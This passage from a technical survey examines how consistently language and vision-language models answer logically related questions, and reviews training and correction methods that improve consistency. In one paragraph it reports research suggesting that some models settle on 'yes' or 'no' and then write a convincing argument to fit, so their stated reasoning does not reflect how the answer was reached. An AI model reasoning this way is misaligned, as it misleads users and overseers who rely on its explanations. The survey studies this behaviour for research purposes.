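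Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of words and word fragments of ordinary text. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare. A rare name may occur in only one or two sentences, always with the information in the same order. Training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, greatly improved results on reversal tasks.

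But a model that answers both questions correctly may have learned the two facts separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, 2026) trained models with methods that predict missing words from the text on both sides, and tested them on four reversal benchmarks. The models succeeded only when training had made them predict the name that the reversed question asks for. Their internal representations also suggested that they stored the forward and reverse versions separately. If so, agreement between the two answers is evidence about what the training text covered, but little evidence about whether the model can infer one answer from the other.

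### Is X bigger than Y, and Y bigger than X?

Comparisons avoid one difficulty with reversal, because a model that knows the sizes of two things can compare them in either order without having to produce a new name. The answers to "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" can't both be "yes", and they can both be "no" only if X and Y are the same size.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models such pairs of questions separately and looked for models that systematically answered "yes" to both or "no" to both. The rate reached 13% among production models. It was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, which both reason in writing before answering.

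The models with higher rates also often wrote plausible arguments, but the two arguments conflicted because both were for "yes" or both were for "no". Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that these models lean towards "yes" or "no" on certain questions and then produce an argument to match. They call this evidence preliminary. If they are right, a reader who sees only one of the two answers can't spot the problem, because the argument looks sound.

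The rate includes only systematic patterns, so an occasional slip doesn't raise it. The worst model therefore probably contradicts itself on more than 13% of individual answer pairs, and the figures are not comparable with BeliefBank's 27.5% violation rate.

*Aligning with Logic* (2024) proposes a score for a related test, in which the wording of the relation changes and the order of the items stays the same. Let $F(x_i, x_j)$ be the model's verdict on whether item $x_i$ is, say, better than item $x_j$, and $F'(x_i, x_j)$ its verdict when the prompt asks whether $x_i$ is worse. For $n$ items, the score is

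$$s_{\text{neg}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\mathbb{1}\left[F'(x_i, x_j) = \text{not } F(x_i, x_j)\right]$$

A score of 1 means that the verdict flipped every time. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0, so a lean towards "yes" can't raise the score here, although it could in BeliefBank. The formula assumes that there are no ties, so a model loses a point when it correctly answers "no" to both questions about two equally good items.

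### Does step-by-step reasoning reduce contradictions?

The comparison questions give the best evidence that reasoning makes models more consistent. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never gave systematically contradictory answers, while some models did so for up to 13% of pairs. But these models also differ in size, age and training, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) provides further evidence that reasoning helps, in a test where the prompt contains the facts. It tested 16 open models on sets of premises, some of which contradicted each other, and measured how often the models detected the contradictions. Among the models not trained to reason, the five small ones scored 0.000 whether the contradiction came early or late, and the two larger ones scored 0.000 and 0.003. Models trained to reason detected contradictions more often,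 but none reached the benchmark's pass mark of 0.95. The models without that training seemed to treat the task as an ordinary chain of deductions, without checking whether the premises were consistent.

It is easier to get a model to notice a contradiction within a prompt than one between two answers it gave in separate conversations, so even the better scores are weak evidence of whether a model's own answers agree.

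The strongest evidence against language models agreeing with themselves comes from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares results with and without a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. Its main score is for families of logically related problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for steps |
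|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.3 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with explicit reasoning | 86.6 | 86.6 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. Even GPT-5.4's explicit reasoning made no difference to the total, whereas the larger model scored 26 points higher than the smaller one. The paper concludes that the gap in consistency depends on a model's capabilities, not its prompt.

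The totals are identical, but explicit reasoning changed which problems caused errors. It helped with nested negation, as in "it is not the case that X is not Y", and with conditional fallacies, such as concluding from "if it rains, the street is wet" that a wet street means rain. It also introduced a new kind of failure on problems with quantifiers, such as "all" and "some". Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 50% on nested negation, its weakest category, compared with 84% on conditional fallacies and 86% on propositional logic. Negation was also the hardest link for the older vision models, so the difficulty has persisted across several generations of systems.

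These results don't refute those of Arcuschin and colleagues, because the tasks differ. A logic problem can be hard even for a model that reasons carefully, while comparing two sizes takes only the two numbers and a subtraction. A model that writes down both numbers before it answers is likely to get both questions right, and two right answers always agree. Reasoning would then reduce contradictions by making each answer more accurate.

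Longer reasoning may not help with facts that a model recalls wrongly or differently from one conversation to the next, because the reasoning takes place inside a single answer. A model could reason at length about whether a sparrow has feet without access to another conversation in which it had called the sparrow a bird. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem with questions that share the same premises. Models may answer one correctly and still give incompatible answers to the others, and most reasoning tests miss this because they score one answer at a time.

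## Can models be made to answer consistently?

The simplest way to make a model more consistent is to train it on implied questions as well as the original ones. Other methods penalize contradictions during training or correct the model's answers afterward. All of these methods usually raise consistency scores, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how closely the test questions resemble the training questions.

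### Adding implied questions to the training data

Ribeiro and colleagues added one implied question to the VQA and SQuAD training sets for each original question from which their rules could generate one. They retrained all seven models and tested them on implied questions written by crowd workers and on rule-generated ones that were not in the training data. The table shows each score before and after retraining, in per cent. Accuracy on SQuAD is measured by F1.

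| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, rule-generated | Consistency, worker-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA (VQA) | 61.5 → 60.8 | 72.7 → 94.4 | 73.0 → 75.6 |
| Count (VQA) | 65.2 → 64.8 | 75.0 → 94.1 | 73.8 → 77.3 |
| BAN (VQA) | 64.5 → 64.6 | 72.4 → 95.0 | 72.3 → 77.9 |
| BiDAF (SQuAD) | 77.9 → 76.4 | 72.1 → 79.1 | 68.2 → 70.9 |
| BiDAF with ELMo (SQuAD) | 81.3 → 80.7 | 72.9 → 81.2 | 70.7 → 70.6 |
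| R-Net (SQuAD) | 79.5 → 79.5 | 70.9 → 79.8 | 66.5 → 68.1 |
| Mnemonic Reader (SQuAD) | 81.5 → 81.3 | 72.2 → 81.5 | 68.7 → 73.9 |

On VQA, retraining removed about four-fifths of the failures on rule-generated questions but only a tenth to a fifth of the failures on worker-written ones. This suggests that the models mostly learned to handle the generator's questions, some of which can be answered from their form alone. For example, necessary-condition questions of the form "Is there a … in the picture?" always have the answer "yes", so a model can learn to answer "yes" to that wording without using the image. The workers also wrote negations and comparisons, which the rules never produce.

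The gains on SQuAD were smaller for both kinds of question, and BiDAF with ELMo did not improve on the worker-written ones. With only 1,027 worker-written questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and only Mnemonic Reader's gain of 5.2 points clearly exceeds that. Even on rule-generated questions, no SQuAD model scored far above 81%. One reason may be that some of these questions have several true answers, and a model can't learn from training which of them the answer key contains.

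Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the technique with SAAA on GQA. Consistency rose from 59.3% to 64.7%, and accuracy fell from 41.4% to 40.4%. The 64.7% is close to the 62.40% that Hudson and Manning reported for a model that was not given the question.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that added questions can introduce new biases and can't cover every implication or every way of wording one. Ideally, a model would work out that if a rose is red, the answer to "Is the rose red?" is "yes", without training on examples of that inference.

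### Generating the questions during training

A fixed set of added questions contains only what its rules can produce, so two groups trained a second network to write implied questions while the VQA model was learning.

Ray and colleagues call theirs the Consistency Teacher Module. It has two parts, a question generator and a consistency checker, which they trained beforehand, mainly on the logic part of ConVQA. The module then works as follows:

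1. It takes a question-answer pair from the training data, such as "Who is on court? man".
2. The generator uses the image and the pair to write a related question, "Is tennis court empty?".
3. The VQA model answers the new question, here with "no".
4. The checker classifies the new pair as consistent with the original, inconsistent with it, or unrelated.
5. If the checker finds the pair consistent and the VQA model's confidence in its answer is above 0.7, the answer counts as correct, and the model trains on it.
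6. Otherwise, the model does not train on the new question.

Because of the last step, the module never corrects a contradiction. In one published example, a curtain is brown in the original question-answer pair, and the VQA model answers "yes" when asked whether it is white. The checker recognises the contradiction, but the module then discards the question. Ray and colleagues designed it this way because they couldn't be sure of the right answer to a generated question. The model therefore trains only on the generated questions it already answers consistently.

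The table shows perfect consistency for BUTD, in per cent, with and without the teacher.

| Extra training data | Teacher | Logic part | Common-sense part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 36.25 | 26.13 |
| Common-sense questions | no | 34.54 | 26.39 |
| Both parts of ConVQA | no | 54.68 | 24.70 |
| Both parts of ConVQA | yes | 54.60 | 25.94 |
| Both parts and Visual Genome questions | no | 36.40 | 25.22 |
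| Both parts and Visual Genome questions | yes | 51.41 | 27.49 |

Training on both parts of ConVQA raised the score on the logic part by 18 points, and using the teacher did not raise it further. On the common-sense part, the best result was 27.49%, 1.36 points above the original model. The test has 1,590 images, so if each has one set of questions, the margin of error is about 2 points and the gain could be due to chance.

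The checker may be part of the problem. It classified 90% of pairs correctly on the logic part, but only 64% when the test included common-sense questions, where guessing would give 33%. Ray and colleagues therefore used only its most confident judgements, and about 30% of those were still wrong.

Goel and colleagues trained the VQA model and the generator together. The VQA model answers a question, and the generator turns the question and the predicted answer into an implied question. A three-way switch tells it whether to write an equivalence, a necessary condition or a mutual exclusion. The VQA model then answers the implied question about the same image. The total loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, adds up the errors at each stage:

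$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{question}} + 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{implied answer}}$$

The middle term measures how far the generated question differs from the one that the 2019 rules would produce.

Goel and colleagues tested whether the generator was useful by comparing it with simply adding the rule-generated questions to the training data. The table shows consistency in per cent.

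| Test questions | Model | Before | Added questions | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-generated | BUTD | 65.3 | 93.1 | 88.1 |
| Rule-generated | BAN | 69.0 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Rule-generated | Pythia | 70.0 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| Human-written | BUTD | 67.14 | 74.24 | 74.38 |
| Human-written | BAN | 66.57 | 74.33 | 74.61 |
| Human-written | Pythia | 70.89 | 76.19 | 76.55 |

The generator scored higher than the rule-based method on the human-written questions, but by less than 0.4 points for every model, which is within the margin of error even for a test of 30,963 questions. This difference is too small to support the conclusion by Goel and colleagues that the generator generalises better. The scores are probably similar because a filter removes any generated question that is not very similar to the rule-generated one during training, so both methods train the VQA model on nearly the same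 questions.

The generator also makes mistakes. It produced "Are 3 devices in the picture?" as the equivalent of "How many devices are in the picture? 5", and "Is this a natural screen tv?" from "Is this a flat screen TV? yes".

Both methods gained about 5 to 8 points on human-written questions, compared with 3 to 6 for the three VQA models in the 2019 study. The gains were probably larger because Goel and colleagues' annotators wrote the same three types of question that the rules generate, whereas the 2019 workers could write any implied yes/no question. Even so, the trained models score clearly above the roughly 67% that a program would get by always answering "yes". Accuracy on the original questions stayed the same or rose by up to 0.9 points.

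### Reversing comparisons in text

The same approach works for questions about text that compare two things. Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, generated two kinds of extra training question:

- **Symmetric:** a word in the question changes to its opposite, and so does the answer. If the sun appears larger from Mercury than from Earth, it appears smaller from Earth.
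- **Transitive:** two questions about cause and effect combine into one. If a tsunami makes wood more moist, and more moisture means more weathering, then a tsunami means more weathering.

They also added a consistency loss. For a symmetric pair, it is the gap between the log-probabilities that the model gives to the two correct answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = \left|\log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a' \mid q')\right|$$

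This loss is zero if the model gives both correct answers a probability of 0.9, or if it gives both 0.1. Only the ordinary loss for wrong answers pushes the two probabilities up. The consistency loss is off at the start of training, when the model's answers are too inaccurate for it to be useful.

Asai and Hajishirzi tested the language model RoBERTa on three datasets. WIQA asks about causes and effects, and QuaRel asks about comparisons of quantities. They tested on only the comparison questions in HotpotQA, which ask about pairs of things such as magazines. The table shows the percentage of examples that break the symmetric or transitive rule.

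| Dataset | RoBERTa | Added questions | Added questions and consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA | 12.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| QuaRel | 19.2 | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| HotpotQA | 65.2 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The most striking result is on HotpotQA. Before the extra training, RoBERTa often gave the same answer to a question and its opposite, as if it had ignored the word that reversed the meaning. HotpotQA's training questions include no such pairs, so RoBERTa could score well without using that word. After training on reversed questions, it made this mistake about a tenth as often. Its F1 on the original questions rose from 75.5 to 78.0, perhaps because the reversed questions made it read the comparisons more carefully.

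The consistency loss contributed much less. It helped on QuaRel but made almost no difference on WIQA, and it slightly worsened both consistency and F1 on HotpotQA.

Asai and Hajishirzi also trained RoBERTa on rewordings that followed no logical rule, to check whether the logic of the new questions had helped or only their number. On WIQA, violations stayed at 12.3%, so the logic mattered. But on QuaRel, rewordings alone reduced violations to 14.5%, achieving most of the improvement that the logical questions gave. Their statement that rewording gives no notable gain therefore holds only for WIQA.

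### Working through the image in the right order

Adding questions changes what a model practises, but not how it reaches an answer. Two groups tried to change that as well.

Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that a model should use the same part of the image to answer a reasoning question and the perception question behind it. Many VQA models use attention, a set of weights that determines how much each region of the image contributes to the answer. Their method, SQuINT, adds a loss that makes these weights similar for the two questions. They report that it made models about 5% more consistent and slightly more accurate on the reasoning questions.

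Independent tests found much less improvement. Tascon-Morales and colleagues reimplemented SQuINT for BAN, trained it five times, and measured the share of implications its answers respected. Consistency rose from 69.45% to 69.87%, which is less than the variation between runs. On the retina images, it fell slightly, from 89.95% to 89.39%. The first of these tests used a different model and score from the original study, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest that the benefit is small or depends on the model.

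A model can attend to the same part of an image for two related questions and still give incompatible answers, such as that the bananas are ripe and that they are mostly green. Similar attention may also be as much a result of consistency as a cause. When Goel and colleagues trained Pythia on implied questions, the average distance between its attention maps for a question and its equivalent roughly halved, although the training didn't require this.

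Jing and colleagues went further by making the model answer the sub-questions on the way to the long question, like the turns of a conversation. Their model represents an image as a network of objects and updates the network in several rounds, guided by the words of the question. A question takes as many rounds as it has nouns. "Is the standing man to the left of the dog wearing glasses?" has three, so the model answers it after the third round. It answers the sub-question "Is there a man to the left of the dog?" after the second.

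They also added a consistency constraint. Let $a_Q$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer to the long question, and $a_i$ the probability for a sub-question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \max(\log a_Q - \log a_i,\; 0)$$

If the model gives the long answer a probability of 0.8 and the sub-answer only 0.5, the penalty is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the probabilities are reversed, there is no penalty, because a part of a question should be easier than the whole.

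The full method can be compared with versions that leave out some of its parts. All figures are percentages. RC(k) is the reasoning consistency score from GQA-Sub for long questions with at least k sub-questions.

| Version | Accuracy, long questions | RC(1) | RC(2) | RC(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of objects only | 65.29 | 57.08 | 41.59 | 33.62 |
| With sub-questions added to the training data | 65.58 | 70.25 | 61.70 | 51.62 |
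| With sub-questions answered on the way | 66.08 | 71.35 | 61.26 | 51.64 |
| With the consistency constraint as well | 66.26 | 71.47 | 61.94 | 52.80 |

Adding sub-questions to the training data accounts for 13.2 points of the 14.4-point gain in RC(1). The conversation-like design and the constraint together add about one point. Jing and colleagues say their full model does significantly better than plain data augmentation on questions with at least two sub-questions, but the difference there is 0.24 points. Adding sub-questions had a similar effect on the older models, raising MAC's RC(1) from 56.10% to 65.78% and LCGN's from 57.37% to 68.93%.

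The same software generated the training and test sub-questions, so these gains may not carry over to sub-questions that people write. Although the models got better at answering the sub-questions, their accuracy on the long questions barely changed, and MAC's fell by a point.

### A penalty for contradictions

Tascon-Morales and colleagues designed a loss that applies to any implication, including those that hold in only one direction. Let $\pi_1$ be the probability that the model gives to the answer in the sufficient question-answer pair, and $\pi_2$ the probability for the necessary pair. For example, "What colour is the rose? red" implies "Is the rose white? no", so the model contradicts itself when $\pi_1$ is high and $\pi_2$ is low.

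The loss has two parts, which correspond to two ways of reading the implication:

1. If pair 1 is true, pair 2 must be true. The usual penalty for doubting a true statement is $-\log \pi_2$. It should matter only as far as the model accepts pair 1, so its weight is $\pi_1$, which gives $-\pi_1 \log \pi_2$.
2. If pair 2 is false, pair 1 must be false. The penalty for accepting pair 1 is then $-\log(1-\pi_1)$. It should matter only as far as the model rejects pair 2, so its weight is $1-\pi_2$, which gives $-(1-\pi_2)\log(1-\pi_1)$.

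The sum is the consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -(1-\pi_2)\log(1-\pi_1) - \pi_1\log\pi_2$$

The table gives its value for four combinations, using natural logarithms.

| Answers | $\pi_1$ | $\pi_2$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" and probably "white: yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.84 | 1.45 | 3.29 |
| "Red" and probably "white: no" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
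| Another colour and probably "white: yes" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Another colour and probably "white: no" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The penalty for the contradiction is about ten times the next largest. The other three penalties are not zero because the model is still slightly uncertain, and they fall to zero as $\pi_1$ approaches 0 or $\pi_2$ approaches 1.

The loss always falls when $\pi_2$ rises and when $\pi_1$ falls, regardless of which answers are right. In the training data, both pairs have correct answers, so lowering $\pi_1$ moves the model away from a correct answer. A model that rejected every sufficient pair would have no consistency loss. Tascon-Morales and colleagues therefore add this loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the ordinary loss for wrong answers. As they increased $\lambda$, consistency kept rising, but accuracy rose only briefly and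 then slowly fell.

To train with the loss, they needed to know which question-answer pairs imply which. For VQA-Introspect, they relied on BERT's labels, as they did for their consistency score. The labelling had four steps:

1. They trained BERT on natural language inference.
2. Simple rules turned each yes/no question and its answer into a sentence.
3. BERT judged each pair of sentences in both orders. Entailment in one order means an implication in that direction, and entailment in both means equivalence. If BERT judged both orders neutral, the pairs were unrelated.
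4. They trained BERT further on the 2,000 hand-labelled pairs, and then let it label the rest.

BERT mislabelled about a fifth of the validation pairs, so training probably penalised some answers that did not conflict. Its errors involved negations, odd scenes, such as a cat typing a text message, and questions that refer to the image, such as "is this animal real?".

The new loss raised LXMERT's consistency on VQA-Introspect from 76.24% to 78.75%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 75.10% to 75.17%. BAN's consistency rose from 69.45% to 70.38%. The largest gain was on the retina images, where the dataset records the implications, so BERT was not needed. Consistency there rose from 89.95% to 95.78%, and accuracy from 81.15% to 83.59%. An earlier method by the same group, which assumes that a correct answer to the main question always implies the sub-answers, reached 94.20% consistency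 and 83.49% accuracy. Most of the gain on retina images therefore doesn't depend on the new loss.

The paper also reports a much larger effect for LXMERT. It reports that the method corrected 4,553 of 5,771 contradictory pairs (78.9%) and turned 1,562 of 44,111 consistent pairs into contradictions. That leaves 2,780 contradictory pairs, a fall of 52%. But in the main results, the share of violated implications fell by only 11%, from 23.76% to 21.25%.

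These counts may imply a higher starting consistency because the total includes unrelated pairs. That can't explain why the falls differ, since the total is the same before and after training and cancels out. The paper doesn't give the source of the counts, but they might come from a run with a larger $\lambda$, which raises consistency further. The main results are averages over five training runs, so the rise from 76.24% to 78.75% is the safer measure of the gain.

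### Correcting answers afterwards

If the implications are known, a simpler option is to leave the model as it is and change its answers when they conflict. Tascon-Morales and colleagues tried this with LXMERT on yes/no questions, where changing an answer means reversing it. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.10 | 76.24 |
| Training with the consistency loss | 75.17 | 78.75 |
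| Reverse a randomly chosen answer in each conflict | 69.67 | 75.99 |
| Reverse the first answer | 73.81 | 71.94 |
| Reverse the second answer | 65.82 | 87.56 |

All three reversal rules lowered accuracy because none of them accounts for which answer is more likely to be wrong. BERT's mistakes make this worse, since a false implication can cause a rule to reverse a correct answer that did not conflict with any other answer.

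A better method would take the model's confidence into account. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "white" 0.4 when asked about the rose's colour, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether it is white. Its preferred answers, "red" and "yes", contradict each other. If red and white are the only options, there are two compatible combinations:

- "Red" and "no" have a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18.
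- "White" and "yes" have a combined probability of 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28.

The most probable compatible pair of answers is "white" and "yes". If the rose is red, the correction has replaced one right answer and one wrong one with two wrong ones. A third question can prevent this. Suppose the model also gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked whether the rose is red. The combination for a red rose now scores 0.18 × 0.8, or 0.144, and the one for a white rose scores 0.28 × 0.2, or 0.056, so the correction now picks "red". This kind of correction therefore works best when there are many linked questions and the model answers most of them correctly.

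*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) applies this idea in a system called ConCoRD. A separate natural language inference model predicts which candidate answers are compatible, and a solver picks the most probable compatible set. Kassner and colleagues had earlier used a solver to correct Macaw's answers in BeliefBank, but with rules that people had selected. ConCoRD needs neither these rules nor retraining of the question answering model, and the paper reports improved performance.

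However, it takes more computation for every answer, because it needs candidate answers and a compatibility judgement for each pair it compares. The best inference model also varied between subject areas, and the researchers couldn't identify what made one suitable. BERT's errors in labelling VQA-Introspect show why this choice matters, since a wrong judgement can create a conflict where there is none.

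### Training language models on logical rules

Retraining a language model on the rules avoids the extra work when it answers questions. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) retrains models, called LoCo-LMs, with an objective based on the probability that their answers satisfy a set of logical constraints.

One rule might be that if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet. If a model gives "A sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "A sparrow has feet" a probability of 0.2, and its two answers are independent, it breaks the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Training of this kind reduces that probability. As with the loss for VQA, the model can do this by raising the probability that sparrows have feet or by lowering the probability that they are birds, so the training must also keep its answers accurate.

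The paper reports that LoCo-LMs were more factual and more self-consistent than ConCoRD, especially on facts that were not in their training data. The gains on unseen facts matter more because a model can't get them by memorising answers, and the researchers take these gains as a sign that the objective gives structure to the model's concepts. But this kind of training doesn't guarantee consistent answers, and the paper leaves provably consistent reasoning for future work.

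### Rewarding agreement in vision-language models

Newer vision-language models can learn from rewards instead of fixed answers. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* uses this approach to train ConVLM, which is based on the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The training has three stages:

1. GPT-4.1 writes two linked questions and their answers for each of 5,000 photographs. Nobody checks the answers, and the paper notes that they are often wrong.
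2. The model produces eight answers to each question.
3. Each answer earns 1 point if it matches GPT-4.1's answer, and another 0.5 if it agrees with the corresponding answer to the linked question. The training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Each answer gets 1 point if it is correct, plus 0.5 points if it agrees with its partner, even if it is wrong.

The agreement reward needs an answer key, although the paper presents it as a signal that doesn't need strictly correct answers. The program that awards it counts two answers as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong, so even the version trained on agreement alone depends on GPT-4.1's answers.

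The table shows results for the smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the model. V\*Bench is a separate benchmark that tests whether a model can find details in an image. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Both answers right | Consistency | Accuracy on V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 33.23 | 41.89 | 64.39 |
| Agreement reward only | 61.74 | 67.12 | 75.51 |
| Both rewards, with agreement worth 0.3 | 60.26 | 67.41 | 76.25 |
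| Both rewards, with agreement worth 0.5 | 64.44 | 69.34 | 80.21 |
| Both rewards, other training questions | 41.69 | 49.89 | 75.39 |
| Ordinary training on GPT-4.1's answers | 67.04 | 72.55 | 57.72 |
| Ordinary training, then both rewards | 67.94 | 73.78 | 76.04 |

Ordinary training on GPT-4.1's answers, errors included, made the model more consistent than the rewards did, but it lowered accuracy on V\*Bench by almost 7 points, while the rewards raised it by almost 16. The researchers conclude that ordinary training fits the model too closely to questions like those in ConVBench, their own benchmark, so they prefer rewards. V\*Bench has only 191 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The gap between the two methods is much larger, but the smaller differences in the last column are not reliable.

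The choice of training questions mattered most. When the researchers replaced the paired questions with 5,000 examples from another dataset, consistency reached only 49.89%. The paired questions resemble those in the benchmark. Most of the benchmark's photographs come from the same collection, and a vision-language model drafted both sets of questions. As with the questions added in 2019, part of the gain may come from practice on one kind of question.

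The agreement reward's own effect is harder to judge because the version the paper labels as lacking it only lowers the reward from 0.5 to 0.3. None of the reported experiments rewards correct answers alone, which would be the natural comparison.

The larger, 7-billion-parameter version rose from 53.32% to 73.36% in consistency, close to the 76.76% of GPT-4.1, which wrote its training questions. Most of this rise comes from the model answering more questions correctly. The published figures imply that its accuracy on single questions rose from about 56% to 80%. At 80% accuracy, two unrelated answers would both be right or both be wrong about 68% of the time. If the two questions in each pair are equally hard, Cohen's kappa rose from about 0.05 to 0.16, so the model's answers became somewhat more connected, but only to about the level of GPT-4.1's (0.19).

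ConVLM trained on both questions in each pair. Training on only one may not be enough, since Qwen3.5-27B still contradicted its own correct counts more than half the time after training on block counts alone.
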